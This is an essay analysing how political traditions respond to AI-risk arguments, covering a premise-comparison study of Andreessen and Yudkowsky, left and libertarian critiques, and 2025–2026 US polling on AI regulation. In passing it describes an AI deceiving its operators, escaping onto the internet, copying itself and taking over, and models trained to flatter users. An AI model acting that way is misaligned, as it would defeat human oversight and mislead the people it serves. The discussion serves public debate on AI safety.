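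Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI and broke the arguments into premises. A third compared the results and produced a final version. The premises were of five types: factual claims ("crime has risen by 5 per cent"), causal claims ("more patrols will reduce crime"), evaluative claims ("safety matters more than privacy"), forecasts and definitions.

The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could believe both. If not, they identified the premises that clashed. They classified a clash as a root if it didn't depend on any other, and as a derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled an earlier one. They found four clashes between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, two of them roots.

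| Type | Andreessen | Yudkowsky | Root or derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable. | The critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security. | Root |
| Causal | The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that can destroy the world but that a bug could derail. | An AI that can find security flaws will be able to reach the internet. | Root |
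| Forecast | It is an extraordinary claim that AI will destroy humanity. | An escaped AI could improve itself until it was able to kill everyone. | Derives from the causal clash |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science. | Self-improvement gives a concrete account of how the disaster would happen. | Derives from the factual clash |

Across the podcast, Truong and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk come mainly from different beliefs about cause and effect, especially about whether designers can anticipate what a complex system will do. They found little disagreement about moral values. When they compared the AI scientist Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, they found that the two disagreed partly about whether people would get a second chance after a serious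 failure. Thierer's faith in trial and error depends on the same question. This is fairly encouraging because research can settle a dispute about causes more easily than one about values.

The comparison of Andreessen with Yudkowsky is less convincing. As the models recorded it, Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals will be able to deceive its operators and escape. Andreessen could accept this and still insist that no AI will ever have goals. That claim is central to his essay, but the comparison doesn't include it among the premises, so it misses what may be the most important difference between the two men. The factual clash is also odd, because Yudkowsky describes a specific way for an AI to escape, not a test that somebody could safely run.

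The evidence comes from a single podcast. About 88 per cent of the guests who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60 per cent were academics or technology executives. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the models' work. In November 2025 one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, but by June 2026 both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. However, they compared the chains with AI-written summaries, not with the interviews themselves.

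Truong and colleagues also don't judge whose premises are true, and they assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. So their method can't detect when someone rejects an argument out of distrust or because they have money at stake, both of which are plausible in Andreessen's case.

### Libertarians and the fear of a controller

Andreessen's essay also contains a libertarian argument about who supports regulation. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. Like Thierer, Andreessen suspects that AI rules sought by sincere campaigners will end up protecting large companies. He concedes that exposing people's motives isn't enough to answer their arguments. A test of motives would also disqualify him, because his firm invests in technology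 companies and would gain from weaker rules.

This objection concerns the remedy, and the danger could be real even if every proposed regulator would serve the industry. Libertarian premises offer good reasons to take the danger seriously. Someone who tests a rifle in a crowded street violates the rights of people who never agreed to the risk, even if no bullet hits anyone. A company that took a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody would violate people's rights in the same way, on a much larger scale.

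On the question of design, which Truong and colleagues found at the centre of the dispute, a consistent follower of Hayek also ought to be closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen. The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends* quotes Hayek's admission that with a spontaneous order, such as a market, people can determine "only the general character of the resulting order and not its detail". He could accept this in a market, where people keep adjusting to one another. Training an AI likewise produces results that nobody designed in detail. Anyone who doubts that officials can direct an economy should probably also doubt that engineers can dictate the aims of a system they don't fully understand.

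Libertarians find it hard to consider a safety argument that ends with a licensing agency or a world authority over computing, because they distrust such bodies. Their distrust isn't unreasonable, since a body able to stop every dangerous AI project would have enormous power and might abuse it. Andreessen fears that "thought police" will use alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, to control what AI may say. Libertarians would probably accept strict liability for developers more easily, but it couldn't compensate anyone if humanity went extinct.

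E/acc's founders rely on competition between many AI systems for safety. They should therefore be open to a warning that a single AI might outcompete all the others, because that would end the variety they value.

Some people with similar views don't accept that it would be bad for machines to replace humanity. Lovely's 2024 *Jacobin* cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, opens with the Google co-founder Larry Page, who considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, asking whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Neither better evidence about how AI systems behave nor a more trustworthy messenger would change Sutton's mind, because he disagrees with most people about what is worth preserving.

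### The left that thinks AI doesn't work

Many left-wing critics reject the claim that AI will outdo people, because they think it barely works now. Writing in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans traces much of this view to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of words cannot "in principle" learn what they mean. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in what models can do would count against this. Her claim is therefore untestable, much as Andreessen says the safety argument is.

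People who hold this view often treat warnings of catastrophe as advertising, because a product that the public believes could end the world will seem impressive. Bender told Jaffe in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* that AI's boosters and its doomers take "the same position", because both say that an extremely powerful technology is inevitable and will be here soon.

Advertising may explain why some chief executives talk about extinction, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky does, since he wants governments to stop the product from being built. The explanation fits Andreessen even worse, because he has AI investments to promote and denies the danger. A warning meant as advertising can also be true, as when a missile manufacturer tries to sell a weapon by boasting, accurately, that it could destroy a city.

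The belief that AI doesn't work was easier to defend in 2023. Kagan-Kans notes that the magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's progress would stall, weeks before three much more useful models came out. Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, an angry reply to his article, insists that models are still "fancy pattern-matching machines" that often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". But AI now finishes day-long software jobs and solves problems that no person had solved, so the critics are wrong about what it can do.

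They mistakenly treat a description of how a model works as a limit on what it can achieve. Kagan-Kans compares this to the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. The description is also out of date, since developers now train models to work through problems step by step as well as to predict text. Whether a model truly understands anything matters little for safety, because a model that can get into a hospital's computers endangers patients either way.

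Distrust is probably a large part of why opinion has changed less than the evidence, and there are good reasons for that distrust. Matt Bruenig, the left-wing founder of People's Policy Project, doesn't share the autocomplete view, but he told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said newcomers can't understand why executives would build something they think might destroy the world, and many conclude that the executives don't believe it. He also thinks researchers who expected fast progress have tended to leave universities for companies. People on the left who trust academics and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from sceptics.

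Gita Jackson, who wrote the Aftermath reply, judges AI by asking "who benefits from this?" That is a sensible question to ask about a press release or a new system at work, but answering it doesn't establish whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

These critics could easily accept a different warning, that companies and governments will put unreliable systems in charge of important decisions. Bender told Jaffe about a system at the insurer UnitedHealth that, in her view, effectively automated the denial of health care. Relying on such systems could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. If a government used AI to judge whether an incoming missile was real, for example, a mistake could start a nuclear war.

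### The left that blames profit

Lovely accepts the safety argument and adds a socialist explanation of why companies take such a risk. An obedient AI that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. If a trained model could do a day's work for a few dollars, its developer could profitably run billions of copies. A company that paused until it knew how to set the model's goals might lose these profits to a competitor.

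Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) gives three reasons why people let this continue: they don't know it is happening, they don't believe it will work, or they don't think they can stop it. Accelerationists encourage the belief that it can't be stopped whenever they call AI inevitable, and the left-wing critics who dismiss AI encourage the belief that it won't work. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), concludes that managing AI's dangers will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. A socialist who would never join a campaign led by technology billionaires might join one against that power.

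The science writer Leigh Phillips has remarked that markets have an alignment problem too, because they reward what is profitable even when it isn't what people need. This problem can combine with AI's alignment problem. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, say that developers choose to train models that please users with flattery and false confidence. The company's goal of keeping its customers has then shaped the model's behaviour.

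The analogy makes the safety argument much easier for a socialist to understand, because people on the left already accept that an oil company can do terrible harm without hating anyone, just by pursuing its target. Some of Lovely's left-wing friends go further and tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, to which he replies that this is "not exactly reassuring".

He is right, because a company depends on employees, who can leak documents, go on strike or refuse an order, and on living customers. An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might depend on neither. So a socialist who fears corporations should fear a misaligned superintelligence more.

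The analogy can also suggest the wrong remedy. Schneier and Sanders quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". They would steer AI towards public benefit without slowing it down, and they criticise proposals to pause research for neglecting larger social problems. A reader replied on Schneier's blog that some capabilities are dangerous whoever has them.

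According to the Israeli security firm Dream, suspected Chinese operatives used publicly available AI tools in July 2026 to break into Taiwanese government systems, then extended the attack to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The tools exploited ordinary weaknesses such as guessable passwords, so they mostly did what human hackers already do, but faster. If Dream is right about who was responsible, the motive was not profit, and public ownership of AI companies wouldn't have removed it.

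Public ownership wouldn't solve the problem of goals either. A state laboratory might be under less pressure to hurry, but its researchers would know no better than Google's how to give a superintelligence the right aims. The Chernobyl reactor exploded even though the Soviet state owned it. Socialists who think a technology does harm only because of who owns it can hardly accept this warning, in their case mainly because of a mistake in reasoning. The profit motive may explain why companies are rushing, but it doesn't follow that AI would be safe without it.

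### Srnicek changes his mind about part of it

How people respond to a warning can depend on who gives it, as it did for Nick Srnicek. The host of The Blockchain Socialist told him that the AI safety world had always seemed strange because of its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Srnicek said he had felt much the same. He didn't get on with that crowd "on political and aesthetic levels", which put him off AI safety for a long time.

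He has since come to judge the arguments separately from the people who make them. He now fears that open models could be used to create viruses and attack infrastructure, which he thinks might threaten large groups of people or even all of humanity. He is less worried about a superhuman AI taking over the world, because he thinks this fear rests on assumptions about human-level AI that are unlikely to hold in practice. He didn't say which assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether evidence could change his mind about those too.

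The warning about misuse fits Srnicek's politics well, since he already wants to stop a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. But accepting it takes him closer to the takeover argument than he seems to think. An AI that can help design a virus that threatens humanity already has one of the abilities a takeover would require. He and Yudkowsky would then disagree mainly about whether an AI might use that ability without anybody telling it to. AI agents make the difference between acting on instructions and acting without them less clear, because someone who sends an agent to attack a power grid may not be able to control what it does next.

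Srnicek doesn't want to leave these dangers to the "benevolent whims" of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He calls international supervision "absolutely essential", but admits that it is far from anything governments are considering. To stop any country from releasing a model that helps people make viruses, supervisors would need much the same agreement between rivals as the bans he considers hopeless. Governments that could reach such an agreement would also have most of what they needed to slow AI down.

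## Do these frames change who accepts safety arguments?

Andreessen and Srnicek developed their views on technology over years, but most voters have probably never heard of accelerationism. These voters may still have absorbed parts of the case for faster AI, such as the idea that China will pull ahead if America slows down, and this could affect how they respond to safety arguments.

People may accept a warning about AI when it fits what they already believe. A trade unionist might listen to one about reckless employers, and a conservative to one about foreign enemies. But people may care more about who is making the argument than about the argument itself. In that case, Republicans would worry less whenever Donald Trump dismissed the danger, and Democrats would worry more. Campaigners for AI rules therefore need to know whether people mainly judge the argument or the messenger, so they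 can decide whether to tailor their arguments to each audience or find messengers it trusts.

### How far apart are the parties?

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but by June 2025 the parties were level (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*). In an NBC News poll in early 2026, Democrats were much more negative about AI than Republicans (Allan Smith, 2026, *Poll*). An AP-NORC poll that September found a similar gap over the pace of AI development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

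The partisan gap is smaller on regulating AI, and polls differ on which party supports it more. Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), from March. Democrats were more supportive in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October report from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. They were also slightly more supportive in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters, and in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned about AI's dangers.

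| Poll | Who answered | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| NBC News, reported by Smith, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Negative feelings about AI | 56% | 33% |
| Vanderbilt, reported by Axios, March 2026 | Americans nationwide | In favour of regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
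| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans nationwide | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

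The questions vary too much for the table to show a trend, but the answers suggest that the parties differ more in how they feel about AI than in what they think the government should do. Someone who likes AI and thinks it is developing at about the right speed can still want companies to test it.

Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute surveyed about 339 Republicans, and if it surveyed about as many Democrats, random variation could easily produce a five-point difference. The institute also recruited from online panels that anyone can join, which may misrepresent some groups. It found far less concern among voters under 35 than among those over 65. The AP-NORC poll, which used a panel designed to represent the whole population, found the opposite (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Gallup's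 *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) likewise found attitudes worsening most among the young.

Party is also a crude proxy for the traditions that want faster AI. The Republican Party contains libertarians who oppose almost any AI rule and populists who want strict ones, and few Democratic voters are socialists in Srnicek's sense. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked about ideology, liberals were more likely than conservatives to favour a slower pace (Balara, 2025). But "conservative" covers both Thierer's readers and people who distrust Silicon Valley, so the average could hide a large disagreement among conservatives.

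### What changes with the question

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Support was highest when people chose between mandatory safety standards and no rules for developers. The standards would require companies to stop their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Under the alternative, the law would hold users responsible for anything illegal. Only 8 per cent chose this libertarian option, though more might have chosen a version that kept product recalls and consumer protection law, as Thierer would.

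Voters also preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63 per cent to 17, but they preferred safety standards to the same ban by 66 to 21. Most Americans probably want somebody to be in charge and haven't decided how strict the rules should be, so either result quoted alone could mislead people about support for a pause.

Republicans and Democrats also preferred somewhat different remedies. Republicans were 11 points more likely to support controls on exporting AI to adversaries and 9 points more likely to support national-security testing. Democrats were 6 points more likely to want international coordination on standards. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found a wider split when respondents had to choose between coordinating with other countries, which six in ten Democrats preferred, and having the United States act independently, which six in ten Republicans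 preferred. These differences are consistent with people judging an argument by how well it fits their other beliefs. Some Republicans who would accept a warning that called for Pentagon testing would probably reject the same warning if it called for a global treaty.

The race with China seems to make the most difference. In a Politico poll from September, reported in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead. By contrast, 86 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even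 if it slows down AI development". Neither question included a guarantee that a slowdown would work, but the Politico question included a rival who might take advantage of it.

The race argument may persuade people without making them doubt that AI is dangerous. More evidence of danger wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks a pause would only give China the lead, but an agreement that inspectors could verify might. This also limits what politicians can learn from polls about "concern", because the people who are afraid don't all want the same thing.

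Mentioning China doesn't always have this effect. In the December Fox News poll, only two in ten voters preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, while eight in ten preferred a careful approach. Fox described the lead as a benefit of going fast, while Politico described losing it as a result of caution, and people often care more about losing something than gaining it. Opinion may also have changed between December and September.

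Ordinary enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to make people reject safety rules. Navigator Research found that 57 per cent of people who love the technology want more regulation, as do 62 per cent of frequent users. Half of all respondents listed AI's effect on health and science among their top two reasons for hope, which is close to the techno-optimists' main argument. Most people who find that argument attractive evidently don't draw Andreessen's conclusion from it, and sound more like Crawford, who wants both the cures and the testing.

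The public also worries more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Srnicek ranks the two dangers in much the same order. But 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so most people who put misuse first don't think the danger from autonomous AI is absurd.

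A belief that AI can't be stopped could make people calm or resigned. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared for his job and mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a Republican from New Mexico, also thought AI would keep progressing by itself, and said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Both come close to Mechanize's view of technology, though neither seems to want AI to go faster. Two interviews can't show how common either reaction is, and the polls wouldn't show the difference unless they asked people whether anyone could slow AI down.

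### How to test an accelerationist argument

AI executives have promoted some of these ideas publicly for years. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts they published between 2017 and 2025, comparing the number of sentences that expressed excessive trust in technology with the number that challenged it. The executives varied a lot, but such trust became more common after ChatGPT's launch, often as a promise of utopia with a claim that progress was inevitable. He doesn't claim to know how this affected audiences.

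An experiment could test whether these frames change who accepts safety arguments. Researchers would first record each person's politics and existing views on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good model for this step. Before the survey's experiment, people rated on seven-point scales whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its effects were, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty.

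The researchers would then randomly assign people to read a short passage. One group might read that automation under public ownership could free everyone from work, another that markets direct technology better than officials do, another that each year of delay costs millions of lives, and another that nobody can stop AI. A comparison group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would read the same warning about losing control of AI, then say whether they believed it and whether they supported a specific rule with a stated drawback, such as a six-month delay for safety tests that would also hold up new medical tools. Asking the two questions separately would show whether a passage made people doubt the danger itself or only the proposed rule.

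The researchers could also vary who gave the warning, to separate the effect of the argument from that of the messenger. Each conservative might read the same warning attributed to Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders or no one. If it persuaded conservatives only under Bannon's name, the messenger would matter more than the argument.

Testing whether these frames change support for a safety rule would take a much larger sample than an ordinary poll. If about 70 per cent of people support the rule, researchers would need roughly 2,600 people, half of whom read a passage using one of the frames, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect. To detect a five-point difference between the passage's effect on Democrats and its effect on Republicans, they would need about 10,500. They should also avoid questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. The AI Policy Institute found that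 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, which leaves little room for any argument to raise support.

Surveying people before and after a real event is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because the people who choose to attend are unlikely to be typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people around a talk on extinction at Harvard. It also compares earlier responses to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 per cent of a national sample of voters agreed with the statement, but only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Harvard students are mostly liberal, so being on the left didn't guarantee agreement. The undergraduates may have absorbed the view, common among left-wing academics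 at the time, that talk of extinction was hype.

### Washington turns from safety to speed

The Trump administration provided a rough test of whether voters follow their leaders. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, and in July it published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

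Most Republican voters have not followed their president in opposing AI safety rules. In Navigator Research's poll, 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation nearly two years later. Gallup found that Republican trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting.

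Part of the explanation may be that many Republicans don't know Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 42 per cent of them thought he put innovation first, 28 per cent thought he put safety first, and the rest weren't sure. While 77 per cent approved of his work as president, only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and another 42 per cent had no opinion. Republicans who don't know his position can't follow it, so these polls don't show that Republicans would resist Trump if he campaigned hard against safety rules.

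Democrats may have reacted to Trump more strongly. They went from the less worried party to the more worried one around the time he embraced the industry, as one would expect if people choose positions partly to oppose their opponents. But AI was also improving quickly, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans, were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. So the timing alone can't show that Trump caused the change.

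*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) offers some evidence that people consider the policy itself. It maps which survey answers go together and finds that support for legal rules depends mostly on whether people think existing regulation is adequate, while ideology has little direct effect. Among people who saw AI as a risk, however, attitudes to regulation were more political. This method also can't show which opinion came first, so someone may think existing rules are inadequate because a politician they trust said so.

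Politicians don't always vote with their leaders either. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by withholding federal money from any that did. According to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 17 Republican governors opposed the plan, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senators were less united than that count suggests, because Ted Cruz, the plan's main sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many opponents also cared more about states' rights or protecting children online than about catastrophe. The vote shows that the industry couldn't rely on Republican loyalty, but it doesn't show that 99 senators accepted the safety argument.

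### Bannon and Sanders

Technology investors and populists on the American right disagree about AI, although both groups supported Trump in 2024. In October 2025, David Sacks, the investor Trump chose as his AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. The same month, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed the statement.

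Bannon's opposition to AI fits his older beliefs. He thinks a rich elite is betraying American workers, and he has long attacked transhumanism, the aim of using technology to move beyond human biology. The e/acc founders' indifference to whether future minds are biological is close to what he fears most. But Bannon has also feuded with Elon Musk and other technology billionaires, so opposing AI lets him fight old enemies. Loyalty to a faction within the right might explain why he differs from Sacks, though loyalty to Trump can't.

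Sanders gave a similar warning from the left, and made the loss of control over AI the subject of his April forum with Chinese and North American scientists. He already believed that a few companies were making reckless decisions for everyone else, and the safety argument gave him another reason to object. The forum seems well suited to persuading Democrats, most of whom want to work with other countries on AI. It would probably have persuaded fewer Republicans, because people who think China is the main danger are unlikely to trust Chinese scientists on the subject.

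In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed letting local governments block large ones. A Republican state senator in Oklahoma introduced a bill to halt new data centres until late 2029. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 per cent supported one.

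Many of these opponents are worried about electricity bills, water or noise, so they haven't necessarily accepted a safety argument, though their opposition could still slow AI down. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent would ban a local data centre if the alternative had no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would do so if its AI systems had to follow safety and security rules. The package of rules also included retraining for workers, so the drop isn't clear evidence that safety matters to them. A coalition of people who dislike data centres for different reasons could split if a company offered one group what it wanted.

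### The midterms

Both parties were slow to use AI as an election issue. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that neither was willing to take advantage of public mistrust of the AI companies. Campaign money probably explains some of this caution. Leading the Future, a campaign group that Andreessen's firm helps fund, has supported candidates of both parties. By late October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described Democrats who had begun testing the backlash as an issue for the next presidential election.

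Voters hadn't decided which party they trusted on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead on AI by 42 per cent to 29. But its respondents also wanted a Democratic House by 51 per cent to 39, so the party's 13-point lead on AI was about the same as its 12-point lead overall. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people say they trusted neither party, 39 per cent did so, and the Democrats led by only 23 per cent to 21.

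Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the result is weak evidence of how voters view AI. Only 21 per cent of Americans in Navigator Research's poll put AI among their top five issues, while 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Politicians evidently expected those warnings to win more votes than warnings about extinction, even though most voters say they take that risk seriously.

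### Has AI become as partisan as climate change?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned that AI risk could become as partisan as climate change, but so far it hasn't. When Pew asked Americans about climate change in 2022, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called it a major threat, a gap of 55 points. The largest partisan gaps on AI in 2026 were 22 or 23 points, on questions about people's feelings about AI and its pace. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should prove they can control AI smarter than humans before building it, the parties were one point apart.

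Agreement between voters can disappear within a decade once their leaders take opposite sides, as happened with climate change. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. The parties' feelings about AI seem to have diverged even faster.

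AI differs helpfully in that Republicans disagree about it among themselves, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly by party. In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to a federal evaluation before releasing it. A conservative who fears AI can cite Hawley or Bannon, and a progressive can cite Sanders, so both can accept the warning without feeling that they have joined the other side.

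On the evidence so far, people's other beliefs seem to affect which remedy they prefer, and party loyalty seems to affect how they feel about AI. Large majorities in both parties still support basic safety rules. If that support weakens, the most likely cause is a fight between the new Democratic Congress and Trump. If Democrats passed a strict AI bill with almost no Republican votes and Trump vetoed it, the many Republicans who don't know his position would learn it quickly. They would find it harder to see safety as a Democratic cause if Hawley were one of the bill's sponsors.
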